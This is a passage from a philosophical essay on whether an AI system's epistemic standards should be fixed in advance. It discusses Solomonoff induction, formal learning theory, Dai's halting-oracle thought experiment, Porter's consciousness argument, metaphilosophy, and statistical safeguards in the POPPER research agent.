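Sterkenburg (2026) thinks that if a prediction method must be computable, then there can be no universal one. Solomonoff induction could be defended as the best available compromise, since it learns every computable pattern and is close to computable. He replies that one could just as well say it is neither universal nor computable, because it is optimal only among an odd class of predictors that mathematicians introduced to make the construction work, and nobody can run it.

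He also thinks that advice to approximate the ideal amounts to little more than advice to include as many hypotheses as possible, although any real system has to leave some out.

Sterkenburg's example comes from research on neural networks. Mingard and colleagues (2025) found that networks with randomly chosen settings tend to compute functions that a common algorithm can compress well. They suggested that this bias towards simplicity might help explain why trained networks do well on new cases, and noted a resemblance to Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg finds the bias interesting but the comparison unhelpful, because a preference for what one particular algorithm can compress is still a specific assumption. He would ask instead which kinds of data the bias suits. This seems right, since researchers can get some idea of where a network will fail from the functions it favours, but not from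 its resemblance to an ideal that never fails.

The strongest argument for fixing an AI system's epistemic standards in advance relied on a rule general enough to contain every other method. That rule can be defined mathematically, but no system can run it. Any fixed rule that a system can run has gaps, so a designer who chooses fixed standards has to hope that the gaps are unimportant.

### Questions that no method can settle

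Formal learning theory grew out of the work of Putnam and the computer scientist E. Mark Gold in the 1960s. Learning theorists study whether, for a given question, any method is sure to reach the right answer eventually and stay with it, even if the method can't detect when it has done so. They do this for each question separately instead of looking for one method that suits them all.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) defines a hypothesis as refutable if observations will eventually rule it out whenever it is false, and verifiable if observations will eventually establish it whenever it is true. "All observed ravens are black" is refutable but not verifiable. An ornithologist who accepts it after seeing one black raven, and gives it up only on seeing a raven of another colour, will end up right in every possible case. A sceptic who waits for proof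 will never reach an answer if all the ravens are black. Anyone who wants to be sure of eventually getting the right answer therefore has to generalise, although this doesn't solve Hume's problem, because it doesn't show that the next raven will be black.

The same reasoning gives a limited answer to Goodman's puzzle. Suppose the only possibilities are that all emeralds are green or that they switch to blue after some date. A learner who predicts green until a blue emerald appears will settle on the truth either way. A learner who always expects the switch to come next will never settle on "all green", even if it is true. The argument doesn't depend on which words are simpler, so it also holds for people who grew up with the word "grue". But with a different list of possibilities, it can favour "grue".

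A method can sometimes settle a question even if no observation refutes either answer. Suppose either all but finitely many swans are white, or all but finitely many are black. Any finite number of black swans could be exceptions to the first hypothesis, so a learner who waited for a refutation might keep a false hypothesis forever. But a learner who switches whenever more than 70% of the observed swans have the other colour will end up right. The encyclopedia contrasts this rule with a simple reading of Popper, on which people keep a conjecture until something refutes it.

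The general theorem is that a method can settle a question in the limit exactly when each possible answer amounts to a list, possibly infinite, of refutable hypotheses joined by "or". "All but finitely many swans are white" meets this condition because it means there are no black swans, or at most one, or at most two, and so on, and each of these claims is refutable.

Without the assumption about exceptions, no method can settle whether black swans will keep turning up forever. Any learner could see only white swans until it concludes that the black ones have stopped, then see one black swan, then see only white ones until it concludes the same thing again. If this goes on forever, there are infinitely many black swans, but the learner never settles on that answer. If the learner at some point stops drawing the conclusion, it sees only white swans from then on, so the black ones have stopped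 and the learner has missed it.

A similar argument shows that no method can settle whether a sequence of bits is computable. Suppose the sequence consists of 0s until the learner answers "computable". The next bit then differs from the one that the first program on a list of all sequence-generating programs would output at that position. The 0s resume until the learner gives the same answer again, when the next bit differs from the second program's output, and so on. If the learner gives this answer infinitely often, the sequence eventually differs from every program's output, so it is uncomputable. If the learner eventually stops giving it, the sequence ends in an endless run of 0s, so it is computable. Unlike Putnam's argument, this one applies even to uncomputable learners.

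### A box that solves the halting problem

Observations alone cannot settle whether the world is computable. Whether a learner should be able to consider an uncomputable world is a separate question. A Solomonoff reasoner's hypotheses are all programs, so on the usual reading it gives uncomputable worlds zero probability.

The halting problem is to determine, for any given program, whether it will eventually finish or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. If one could, someone could write a second program that used the first to check whether it would itself finish, and then did the opposite, which is the same trick Putnam used. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that always gives the right answer.

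*is induction unformalizable?* (Dai, 2005) tells a story in which aliens offer to sell people sealed boxes that they claim are halting oracles. Scientists test a free sample in every way they can think of and find nothing wrong, but the AI that protects Earth from interstellar fraud forbids people to buy the boxes. Its prior covers only computable worlds, so it assigns halting oracles zero probability and concludes that the sample has been right so far by pure chance.

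Dai thinks people would reasonably come to believe the aliens, so this prior must leave out part of what we mean by induction. A prior based on a more powerful kind of computer would have the same problem, because it would give zero probability to even more powerful machines. Dai had earlier proposed measuring an object's simplicity by the length of its shortest description in set theory, the language in which mathematicians can state nearly all of mathematics. But a prior based on this measure gives zero probability to a device that could tell whether any statement of set theory is true.

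He later gave a more general argument in his list *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*. For any probability distribution over whole numbers, there is a smallest number to which it gives a probability below some extremely small threshold. That phrase is a short description of the number, so a prior that favours short descriptions should have given the number a higher probability. One reader objected that Solomonoff induction wouldn't count the phrase as a description, because nobody can use it to compute the number. Dai answered that we cannot rule out a physical process that could find the number and show it to us. Another reader noted that the phrase refers to the distribution, so the full description is short only if the distribution is simple to define.

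Dai's side also has a difficulty, because no computable method can settle, from the box's answers alone, whether all of them are right. If the box reports that a program halts, the scientists can confirm this by running the program, but if the box is wrong they will wait forever. Suppose a computable method could settle on "genuine" if and only if every answer was correct. Once it had settled, anyone could work out the box's future answers by trying possible continuations and discarding those that made the method change its verdict, until all the remaining ones had the same next answer. That would solve the halting problem by computation, which is impossible. The scientists can believe the box is an oracle, but if their reasoning is computable, they can't reliably find out whether it is.

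### Predicting the box without believing in it

Dai raised the problem again in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution* (2009), and Yudkowsky replied that Solomonoff's prior can be used to predict about as well as any computable method, without assuming that the universe is computable. The scientists' reasoning about the box is presumably computable, so it is one of the programs in the mixture, and the dominance property limits how far it can outperform the mixture, whatever the box does.

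Much simpler programs in the mixture could use the box too. One such program might treat the box's answers as forecasts, predicting that a program will stop if the answer is "halts" and keep running if the answer is "doesn't halt". It contains no theory of uncomputable physics, but if its predictions keep succeeding, it gains weight and the AI comes to rely on the box. So the AI in Dai's story should probably have let people buy a box.

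Dai answered with cases in which the Solomonoff reasoner does worse. In one, a being with an uncomputable machine runs Putnam's construction against the reasoner itself. If the reasoner has to guess each bit, it is wrong every time, whereas someone who always guesses 0 is right infinitely often. Yudkowsky replied that the guarantee applies to the reasoner's probabilities, not its guesses. If a program for fair coin flips is 5 bits long, the reasoner's log loss can exceed that program's by at most 5 bits over the whole infinite sequence. Its probabilities must therefore approach one half, although they are always on the wrong side of it. Both are right by their own measure of success, but an agent that has to choose between two options may care more about Dai's.

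Dai also described a game without an opponent. The "busy beaver" number BB(n) is the longest running time of any program of size n that eventually finishes, and it grows faster than any computable function. The game uses a sequence of bits made of runs of 1s with lengths BB(1), BB(2), BB(4), BB(8) and so on, with a 0 after each run. In every round, a player can bet on 1 for a sure payoff of 2^(−100), or bet on 0 and receive a payoff of 1 if the next bit is 0. Someone who knows the pattern should soon bet only on 1, because the 0s become too rare.

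The Solomonoff reasoner keeps giving small probabilities to simple stopping points, such as twice the length of the previous run. Whenever such a probability exceeds 2^(−100), it bets on 0 and forgoes the sure payoff. After the first few runs, these bets never win, because the true stopping points are too complex for it to predict. Its losses relative to the informed player grow without limit.

This shows that good probability scores do not guarantee good bets in an uncomputable world. But the reasoner has to make about 10^30 such mistakes to lose one unit, and the human player has to know the pattern beforehand.

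### Forty bits for a million answers

In Dai's story, the AI attributes the box's record to luck. We can check whether a Solomonoff reasoner would do the same. Suppose the scientists take a standard list of programs and ask the box whether each of the first n halts. Its answers form a string of n bits, with 1 for "halts" and 0 for "runs forever".

The Latvian mathematician Janis Barzdins proved in the 1960s that strings like this are highly compressible. To reconstruct all n answers, a program needs only n and the number k of listed programs that halt. It runs all n programs in parallel until k of them have halted, and the rest must be the ones that never halt. Each of these numbers takes about log₂ n bits, so the whole string takes about 2 log₂ n bits plus a constant for the reconstructing program.

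For a million answers, that is two numbers of 20 bits each. The ideal predictor therefore loses at most about 40 bits, plus the constant, on the entire record, while a predictor that treated the answers as coin flips would lose a million. If the constant were 1,000 bits, the average loss would still be only about 0.001 bits per answer. Each doubling of the list adds at most about two more bits. (At one question an hour, the scientists would need 114 years to collect the first million answers.)

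This case supports Yudkowsky's side. The AI can give zero probability to the claim that the box will be right forever and still predict nearly all its answers. It would also reject the hypothesis that the box was just lucky, because programs that reproduce the box's record would vastly outweigh the coin-flip program.

This help is limited in two ways. First, any program that contains a particular value of k eventually runs out of correct answers, so the reasoner must keep moving to new programs and never settles on the single hypothesis that people would choose. Second, only the ideal predictor gets the saving, because it can wait as long as necessary. The time until the last of the k programs finishes grows so fast that no computable time limit is always long enough. An approximation that could actually run would cut off some of the programs it needed. It could still learn to use the box's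 answers to forecast other events, but it could not predict the answers themselves nearly as well.

A box that printed the digits of Chaitin's constant would behave very differently. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin defined the constant as the probability that a program written by flipping coins will eventually halt. Its first 20 binary digits contain enough information to work out which programs of up to 20 bits halt. The digits encode these answers so compactly that they can't be compressed by more than a fixed number of bits. On a million digits, the ideal predictor therefore loses about a million bits, as it would on coin flips.

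This gives Dai a better example. The whole sequence has a short description in words, so a prior that counted such descriptions could give it a reasonable probability. Solomonoff's prior gives it a probability of zero, and no amount of data will change that. But people who understand the description can compute only a limited number of digits, so they would not predict the box any better in the long run.

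Dai suggested that people might gain an advantage by adding an uncomputable device to their thinking. Someone with a halting oracle could work out the digits of Chaitin's constant and predict them perfectly. But if the AI can also see the oracle's answers, its mixture includes a program that does the same calculation. The person has a permanent advantage only if the AI cannot see those answers.

So the reply works quite well as an account of prediction, but less well as one of belief. In his list of open problems, Dai himself asks whether a system that approximates Solomonoff induction might be "good enough" without having what we would call correct beliefs, though in *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* he argues that an agent with such a prior could never realise that the prior was wrong. The missing belief may not matter to someone who only wants predictions, but it will matter to someone who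 also wants the system to understand why the box works.

### A language that can grow

If every fixed language leaves something out, a designer might let the system change its language. In an online discussion, Dai once proposed an agent that would start with a base language and a procedure for extending it. Whenever the agent met something it could not describe concisely, it would add to the language until a short description became possible. Dai did not know what the procedure should be.

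Most of the difficulty lies in deciding when the agent may add a word to its language. A thousand coin flips have no short description, but the agent could invent a one-word name for that exact string of results. This would make the description short without helping the agent predict the next flip. To prevent this, the designer could count the length of each new word's definition in the old language as part of the description's length. But then the new language would have no essential advantage over the old one, and the agent could never add a word for "halting oracle", which no program in the old language can define.

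The agent would also have trouble deciding when to extend its language. It can notice that it has not found a short description, but no program can determine in general whether one exists.

One reader compared the proposal to Turing's 1939 work on systems of logic that grow by adding new axioms, each a statement the system could not previously prove. The process can continue past infinitely many steps, but the steps must then be labeled with ordinals, like those on Yudkowsky's list of things to take on faith. Any language for naming ordinals leaves some out, so the original problem returns at a higher level.

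A more modest rule might let the agent name things without defining them. The agent could introduce a term for "whatever makes this box give right answers" and keep it as long as it proved useful. Scientists have often worked this way, as when biologists used the word "gene" for decades before anyone knew what genes were made of. Such a term would let the agent consider the hypothesis that the box is an oracle without computing what an oracle would say. The designer would still need a rule for deciding which terms are useful enough to keep, and neither Dai nor his readers supplied one.

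### Whether a revisable learner escapes Putnam's argument

Even a good rule for extending the language would not avoid Putnam's argument. A program that revises its own rules still computes one fixed function of the data, so an opponent can run it, see which next bit it gives the lower probability, and add that bit to the data.

Suppose a system uses Laplace's rule for its first ten draws from the urn and then adopts whichever rule would have predicted them best. The opponent alternates colours for ten draws, so the system switches to predicting alternation. The opponent then repeats a colour. The system can revise its rule again, and even its rule for revising, but the opponent's copy of the system makes the same revisions at the same time. Random choices don't help either, because the opponent can use the system's average probabilities.

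A revisable program and a fixed one both miss some computable patterns, so the argument does not favour revisable standards as such. It does count against any designer's claim that a system will never need outside correction because its method is already complete.

If people can add hypotheses or replace a rule, the opponent has to predict both the people and the program. It could do this with a complete simulation of the people, so if human thought is computable, even the people and the program together will miss some computable pattern. But nobody can run such a simulation at present, and the people may notice patterns that the program cannot consider.

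## Whether consciousness and philosophy lie beyond inductive methods

Putnam's argument shows that any inductive method a system can run will fail to predict something. Other critics think a system built on induction would miss important truths even if all its predictions were correct. Mitchell Porter makes this claim about consciousness, and Wei Dai makes a related claim about philosophy.

### Porter's argument

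Porter, a regular contributor to the online forum LessWrong, set out his argument in *Friendly AI and the limits of computational epistemology* (2012). He was addressing people who hoped to build an AI that would share human values. Such an AI would need a true ontology, which is an account of what kinds of things exist. Porter expected its designers to look for one with what he called computational epistemology. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

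1. Computational epistemology finds the simplest state machine that could have produced the data, and nothing more.
2. A description of a state machine specifies how its states cause one another, but not what any of them is like.
3. We know from experience that some states are like something, such as seeing red or being in pain.
4. So an AI that uses only computational epistemology cannot reach the true account of mind.

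A state machine is a set of states with rules for moving between them. A turnstile has two states. A coin moves it from "locked" to "unlocked", and a push moves it back. If we renamed the states A and B, the description would predict the turnstile's behaviour just as well.

Suppose an AI studies people who touch hot pans. It finds that heat on the skin causes a brain state, X, which makes people shout and avoid the pan next time. Porter accepts that the AI could get all of this right. But X appears in its model only as whatever comes between the burn and the shout, and nothing in the model identifies X as pain.

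Solomonoff induction illustrates the problem. Suppose two programs always make the same predictions, but one has 20 extra bits that record how X feels. That program starts with about a millionth of the other's weight, and no observation can change the ratio. The extra bits don't even count as a claim about feeling, since Solomonoff induction uses each program only to calculate probabilities.

Porter calls computational epistemology incomplete, not invalid. He thinks a computer could simulate whatever process produces experience, so a good enough predictor might forecast every word people say about their pain.

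### Building in a mistake about mind

If the AI cannot work out that X is pain, someone has to tell it. Porter worried that the designers would have false beliefs about the mind and build them in. He worried much less about false beliefs in physics, because he expected an AI to be able to compare rival physical theories itself once someone had stated them exactly. He expected this even though he had argued on the forum for years against dogmatism about one interpretation of quantum mechanics. But two theories about which states are conscious may describe the same state machine, so the AI would have no evidence for choosing between them. The designers' belief would then be fixed in the strict sense, even if the system could edit every line of its code.

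One reader asked why this should matter to someone who just wanted a machine that worked. Another answered that an AI could hardly act ethically without knowing who is conscious. The first replied that people can usually tell with their ordinary senses.

According to Porter, people assume that others who resemble them outwardly also resemble them inwardly. An AI could use the same shortcut, with a particular human as its model, but the shortcut is unreliable for creatures unlike that person. The reader thought recognising consciousness was no different from recognising a teacup, which people also do without knowing how. But designers can test a teacup detector on objects that everyone agrees are teacups, whereas they may have no agreed answer to test against for an octopus or a new kind of AI.

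### Whether the model leaves anything out

The most direct attack on the argument came from a reader who called it a category error, like thinking that our knowledge of chip design is incomplete because it doesn't account for Java classes. Classes are the units that make up a program in the Java programming language. They don't appear in a circuit diagram, but the chip needs nothing extra to run the program. Pain might similarly be a pattern in what the brain does that is hard to see in a list of states. Another reader pointed out that people who examine the ones and zeros on a DVD are not watching the film.

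The analogy assumes that pain is a matter of what the brain does. Someone who knew everything the chip was doing could eventually work out everything there is to know about the program. Porter denies that anyone could work out what pain feels like from facts about the brain. In an earlier essay, *How to get that Friendly Singularity*, he accused materialists of "stealth dualism" when they say that a perceived colour just is a category in the brain. In his view, they equate two things that are nothing alike. He also argued that no arrangement of colourless particles contains an actual shade of blue.

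A reader of that essay suggested why experience might seem to include an extra ingredient even if it doesn't. Some programming languages let a program create symbols that it can tell apart but has no other information about. People may be in the same position with red and green, able to distinguish them but unable to find anything in either to describe. Porter replied that colours are phenomena, not labels, which only repeats his premise. The analogy explains why people would find that premise convincing even if it were false, though it doesn't refute it.

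### How much experience can show

Self-observation can mislead. People who burn a hand on a hot dish usually remember feeling the pain and then pulling the hand away. Another reader of *How to get that Friendly Singularity* pointed out that the reflex runs through the spinal cord, so the hand moves before the signal reaches the brain. The reader concluded that a brain that misremembers the order of events in this way could not discover its own nature just by observing itself. Porter replied that observation from outside can mislead too, and that people draw mistaken conclusions about consciousness because of what they believe about physics.

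People can evidently be wrong about the order of their experiences, but this doesn't show that they can be wrong about whether the burn hurt. Porter's argument against computational epistemology depends only on the claim that it hurt. His own theory of mind depends on more, because he takes the apparent unity of consciousness as evidence that the self is a single physical object, perhaps a mass of entangled electrons in the brain. The burn example should make people doubt conclusions of that kind.

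In *Beware Concept Intuitions*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that distinct concepts can refer to the same thing. People had separate concepts of heat and molecular motion long before anyone discovered that heat in a gas is the motion of its molecules. Hanson is objecting to the philosopher David Chalmers and others, who notice that the concept of feeling something is distinct from the concept of causing something. According to Hanson, they infer from this that people must know about their feelings in some way that doesn't depend on causes.

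Porter doesn't make quite this inference, because he thinks colours have effects. We see them and talk about them. This helps him explain how we know about colours, but causes and effects are exactly what a state machine describes, so whatever led Porter to write that experience is more than a state machine would lead an unconscious simulation of him to write the same thing. He can answer that he has the experience itself as evidence and the simulation doesn't. Even if he is right, the rest of us would have to decide between them without that evidence.

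### Searching through ontologies

Another reader of Porter's post suggested that an AI could search at random through possible ontologies, then through kinds of ontology, then through kinds of those kinds. The reader did not see why any ontology that people can reach would be beyond such a system.

Porter conceded that an AI could adopt an axiom linking physical states to feelings, and might then reason about feelings that no human has ever had. It might even work out what kind of state machine would feel "meta-meta-pain". But he thought that someone would have to supply the axiom, and that an AI without consciousness still wouldn't know what pain was.

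A random search could find the axiom by chance, but the AI would also need a rule for deciding when to stop searching. If it judges theories only by accurate prediction and short program length, it will reject Porter's account of mind every time it finds it, because a simpler account predicts just as well. The search can therefore help only if the AI can also change its rule for accepting theories.

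Porter suggested transcendental phenomenology as a better rule. This school of philosophy studies the structure of experience from within. He called it a strong candidate for the final answer in philosophy, but admitted he had not verified its claims and methods himself.

His conclusion also assumes that the AI isn't conscious, and he accepts that a conscious AI might feel pain and so know what pain is. His argument is stronger as a criticism of computational epistemology than as a claim about machines, because a person who used only that method would miss the same things as the AI.

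### What holds without Porter's view of consciousness

If Porter is wrong, and pain is whatever brain state has the causes and effects of pain, then the AI's model already includes pain. The AI lacks only the word, which it can learn from how people talk.

Even so, part of his worry about designers remains. Data cannot distinguish between theories that make the same predictions, so an inductive system will choose between them by its prior or keep whatever its designers told it. For example, designers might tell a system that people's lives go well exactly to the extent that they get what they want. The system could learn to predict everything people do and say without finding any reason to doubt this, because the rival view, that getting some of what they want does people no good, predicts the same behaviour.

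Porter thought that some researchers hoped to avoid such mistakes by leaving the hard philosophical questions to an AI, or to simulated human researchers who would work until they agreed on an answer. Yudkowsky, whose plans Porter was criticising, replied that he distrusted this idea too. He argued that philosophical problems are hard because nobody knows which procedure would give the right answer, not because people lack the time to finish a long calculation. To illustrate, he asked readers to imagine someone who claimed to have written a program that needed a thousand years of computing time to solve the problem of free will.

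### Dai on doubting one's own method

In *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* (2010), Dai argues from the progress people have made in thinking about uncertainty, without relying on any view of consciousness. People once had no concept of probability. They then studied gambles and expected value, and later developed subjective probability, Bayesian updating and eventually Solomonoff's universal prior. Now some people suspect that Bayesian updating and the universal prior are both wrong or incomplete. Dai points out that an agent built to maximise expected utility using that prior could never come to suspect this.

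The agent's hypotheses are programs that predict data, and "this prior is wrong" isn't one of them. The agent could predict each sentence of Dai's essay very accurately, because its mixture includes programs that model philosophers. But it would treat the essay as more data, not as a reason to change its prior. If human thought is computable, some program can have the same doubts as Dai, so this limit doesn't apply to computers in general.

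An agent that cannot recognise an error may be able to act well despite it, just as a Solomonoff reasoner can use a halting oracle's answers without believing in the oracle. The counterfactual mugging puzzle shows how far this is possible when the suspected error is in updating. A stranger who is very good at predicting people tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the stranger asks for $100. If it lands heads, the stranger pays $10,000, but only to someone who would have handed over the $100 after tails.

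Before the toss, being the kind of agent that pays is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, or $4,950. But an agent that updates, and first hears of the arrangement after the coin has landed tails, will refuse because paying would now only lose it $100. If the same agent hears of the arrangement before the toss and can commit itself, it will commit to paying, because committing has the higher expected value by its own rule. It then does as well as an agent that rejects updating, without ever concluding that updating is a mistake.

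So the agent can avoid this problem if it anticipates the situation, but not otherwise. Some philosophers would add that refusing after tails isn't an error, since the agent can no longer get the money.

Designers could also tell the agent to do whatever philosophers would recommend after long reflection, and let it predict their conclusions. The agent might then act on a criticism of its prior without accepting the criticism. But the designers would have to choose the philosophers and decide how they should reflect, so they would still need to know which procedure to trust.

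### Where the ability to do philosophy comes from

Dai finds it surprising that people can do philosophy, because it is hard to see how the ability would have helped their foraging or farming ancestors. Perhaps almost every kind of mind has the ability, and expected-utility maximisers are strange exceptions. In that case, designers might produce it in an AI without trying. Perhaps evolution produced it while selecting for something else, and AI training would produce it only if it selected for something similar. Or perhaps people were lucky, and designers would have to understand the ability before they could build it. Dai does not know how to tell which explanation is right.

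He also asked whether the agent would be missing an objective truth. The faults in the universal prior don't seem to depend on anything peculiar to human minds, so he was inclined to think that an agent that couldn't see them was defective, but he wasn't certain. In a later discussion of his *meta questions about metaphilosophy* (2023), one participant suggested that there may be no correct way to do philosophy, just as there are no correct preferences. This is easier to believe about ethics than about the coin puzzle, where the agent itself calculates before the toss that a policy of refusing would lose it money.

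### Williamson's view that philosophy is not special

The Oxford philosopher Timothy Williamson argues that philosophical thought is much more like other thought than many philosophers suppose. If he is right, philosophy may need no method of its own, and an AI that can do science may be able to do philosophy too.

*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, a post from April 2026, sets out what Williamson's view of philosophy implies for automating it. On his view, philosophy is a non-natural science, like mathematics. It differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from one another, and theoretical physics may even be closer to philosophy than to experimental physics. Williamson usually defends this view by arguing that a supposed difference misdescribes philosophy, misdescribes science, or is minor. For example, people often say that philosophers study concepts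 while scientists study things. Williamson replies that philosophers who study knowledge are interested in knowledge itself, just as ornithologists are interested in birds, not the concept of a bird.

Williamson also thinks philosophy advances through small contributions from thousands of researchers rather than a few visionaries. If so, many copies of an AI system could work on separate parts of a problem, as they could in science. His advice to philosophers would suit such a system quite well. According to *Must Do "Must Do Better" Better* (2025), a talk that criticises his approach, he favours precision over profundity, formal models with testable predictions, and close connections with other disciplines.

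The April post nonetheless leans towards Dai's view. It quotes him as saying that people understand the methods of science much better than those of philosophy, and that the two don't look very similar. He finds it suspicious that the same AI methods would happen to work equally well for both.

### No formal model of ideal philosophy

A reply to the April post contrasts philosophy more sharply with science and mathematics. Solomonoff induction is a formal model of ideal science, and logic and set theory provide one for mathematics. These models are far from perfect, but philosophy has nothing remotely like them. If philosophy is just another science, Williamson has to explain why people understand it so much less well.

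People have tried to formalise philosophy. AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* proposes definitions and a tentative formal account of philosophy and wisdom, in the hope of making them easier to automate. This is still far from a theory with theorems about its own performance, so the contrast stands.

It is less clear that the contrast matters for automation. Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, and Sterkenburg doubts that it gives much guidance to designers of real learning systems. AI research agents such as POPPER run experiments and statistical tests without it. They depend more on feedback, such as a failed experiment or a mistake that someone else finds in a proof. As one participant in the discussion of the April post observed, a philosophical hypothesis that is difficult to test doesn't get the same feedback from reality.

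Even agreement about the results may not settle a philosophical question. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it expects a person to take that box alone and leave a second box, which contains $1,000. People who take one box usually end up richer. The same participant was baffled by someone who accepted this and still argued for taking both. Defenders of taking both argue that the predictor has already filled or not filled the closed box, so taking the second one as well always adds $1,000. The two sides agree about the payoffs but disagree about whether average winnings are the right standard for judging a choice. An AI trained to maximise winnings would take one side in this dispute without having considered it.

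Another participant said the difference lies in how philosophers treat concepts. Someone objected that scientists also understand the world through words and concepts that may mislead them, so this is at most a difference of degree. The participant answered that geometers define points and lines and then prove things about them, whereas philosophers also have to ask how people form categories, and have to use categories to do it. This may still be a difference of degree, since physicists have had to rethink concepts as basic as time, though most of their work doesn't require it.

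Philosophy may also look worse than it is because, as several readers of *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* noted, questions tend to stop being called philosophy once people learn how to answer them. Physics was once called natural philosophy, much of philosophical logic had become mathematical logic by about 1930, and decision theory later moved into economics and AI. If "philosophy" means the questions that nobody yet has a good method for answering, its lack of a formal model is partly a matter of definition. But an AI system limited to established methods would then be unable to help with those questions.

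In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Dai notes that people used philosophy to work out the methods of science and the foundations of mathematics, and suggests using it to work out the methods of philosophy too. Solomonoff induction and the objections to it both came from philosophical thinking. A formal model of philosophy would therefore have to describe how people find fault with formal models, including that one. Such a model may be impossible, but people have found faults in formal models without it.

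Designers without a formal model could train an AI on philosophical questions whose answers they are confident about, and hope that it does well on the rest. In a discussion published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, one participant objected that epistemology involves more than extrapolating from labelled examples, and that people should also ask whether the norms the AI follows are plausible in themselves. This check would help to catch an AI that had learned to agree with its trainers for bad reasons, but only if the people doing it could recognise a bad norm.

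## How fixed statistical tests affect scientific discovery

Scientists, unlike philosophers, can often calculate how frequently a rule for accepting results will mislead them. This is probably the best practical argument for fixing such rules in advance. Suppose a researcher tests twenty genes that have no effect on a disease, each at the 5% level. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If the researcher then reports only a gene that tested positive, the result will seem respectable.

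The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Testing each gene at the 0.25% level brings the chance of any false finding back to just under 5%. But researchers have to count every test they ran, including those they abandoned, and the stricter level makes real effects harder to detect.

Researchers can also get a false positive from a single hypothesis if they keep testing it as the data come in. Someone who runs a 5% test on all the data so far after each of five equal batches, and stops at the first positive result, has about a 14% chance of a false positive. Someone who keeps collecting data and testing indefinitely will eventually get one. AI agents that can run hundreds of analyses in an afternoon make both problems worse.

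### Bets against the null hypothesis

Statisticians have developed a kind of test that lets researchers stop collecting data whenever they like. It treats each experiment as a bet against the null hypothesis. The bet must be fair, meaning that a $1 stake returns at most $1 on average if the null hypothesis is true. For example, a researcher who suspects a coin favours heads could stake $1 on a bet that pays $1.60 for heads and $0.40 for tails. If the coin is fair, the average payoff is $1.

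The payoff per dollar is called an e-value. The researcher starts with $1 and stakes everything on each new bet, so the e-values multiply. If the null hypothesis is true, the chance that the money ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20, because a higher chance would make the average payoff more than $1. A researcher who rejects the null hypothesis at $20 therefore has a false-positive rate of at most 5%. Three experiments with e-values of 4, 3 and 2 would together be enough, since 4 × 3 × 2 = 24.

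POPPER works this way, with a threshold of 10. Its agents run ordinary significance tests, and a formula turns each p-value into an e-value:

e = κ × p^(κ − 1)

Here κ is a number between 0 and 1. The scores for the hypothesis about the gene ZAP70 fit κ = ½, which makes the e-value 1/(2√p). The second experiment had a p-value of 0.0088 and so an e-value of 5.33, which raised the product from 0.5 to 2.67. (The final total of 30.78 fits if the third experiment, which gave no usable result, counted as a p-value of 1.)

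The freedom to stop at any time means that a single experiment needs stronger evidence to reject the null hypothesis. A conventional test at the 10% level rejects it if the p-value is 0.1 or less, but with this formula, a single experiment reaches the threshold of 10 only if its p-value is 0.0025 or less.

Huang and colleagues tested POPPER on 86 hypotheses from published research in six fields, including sociology, economics and engineering, and on two smaller sets of hypotheses about immune-system genes. POPPER accepted 58% to 64% of the hypotheses that the researchers counted as true. Its rate of false acceptances was highest on the six-field set, at 10.3%, slightly above the 10% limit. Huang and colleagues still counted this as a success because the difference was within one standard deviation. When they replaced the e-values with an older way of combining p-values, POPPER accepted more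 of the true hypotheses, 65% to 80%, but also 17% to 31% of the false ones.

Nine computational biologists tested some of the same gene hypotheses. Their error rates and power were similar to POPPER's, although the sample was too small to show much. POPPER was almost ten times faster.

The guarantee still depends on the agents' judgment, because agents that misuse a test can get a large product of e-values even when the threshold is fixed. When Huang and colleagues used a weaker language model, Claude Haiku 3.5, POPPER accepted 78% of the false hypotheses in one gene set. In their analysis of failures, the most common causes were misread p-values (36%), experiments that could reveal little (28%) and experiments that did not follow from the hypothesis (17%).

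POPPER also tests only the hypothesis that a user gives it. If it finds an effect, it has not shown how the effect works, and it cannot report that the user should have asked about something else.

### When every hypothesis on the list is wrong

Bayesian methods let a system compare several hypotheses at once, but they have a similar limit. Return to the urn, and suppose a system sees 20 draws that alternate strictly between white and black. It has three models, which it considers equally likely at the start. They put the share of white balls at 50%, 20% and 15%, and they give the exact sequence of draws probabilities of roughly 10^−6, 10^−8 and 10^−9. With those figures, the probability of the 50% model after the draws is:

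10^−6 / (10^−6 + 10^−8 + 10^−9) ≈ 98.9%

The system now assigns a probability of nearly 1 to the 50% model, even though all three models assume that the order of the draws is random, and the order is plainly not random.

Under the 50% model, every particular sequence of 20 draws has a probability of about 10^−6, including sequences with no pattern, so the problem can't be detected from that number. Any sequence with ten white and ten black balls would lead to the same 98.9%. Bayes' rule therefore gives the same answer whether the 50% model is a good one or only the best of several bad ones.

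To notice the problem, the system has to check whether the 50% model could plausibly have produced the data. It could use the model to simulate many sets of 20 draws and count how often the colour changes from one draw to the next. Most simulated sets would have between 7 and 12 changes. The real data have 19, which would happen about once in 500,000 sets. The system can therefore tell that something is wrong with the model without having a rival model.

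### Gelman and Shalizi's case for model checking

Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, argue that checks like this are essential to good Bayesian statistics, although Bayes' rule does not include them. They distinguish the statistician from the software that does the updating, which behaves as if one of its models were exactly true. The statistician knows this is almost never so, at least in social science.

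If the truth is outside the software's hypothesis space, more data will usually lead it to the closest approximations it has. If two are equally close, it may switch between them forever. The closest approximation is sometimes good enough, but it can also give badly wrong answers to the question the statistician cares about. The software can't distinguish these cases, because it requires the truth to be "always already partially believed before it can become known".

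In one of Gelman and Shalizi's examples, Gelman and a colleague studied how redrawing electoral districts affects elections in American states. They began with a standard model in which redrawing shifts the advantage towards one party by a constant amount. When they plotted the data, they saw that the model was wrong. A party with a large advantage tended to keep it in states that had not redrawn their districts, but the advantage tended to shrink in states that had, whichever party held it. Redrawing mainly made elections fairer, which they could not have discovered by better estimating the constant in the original model.

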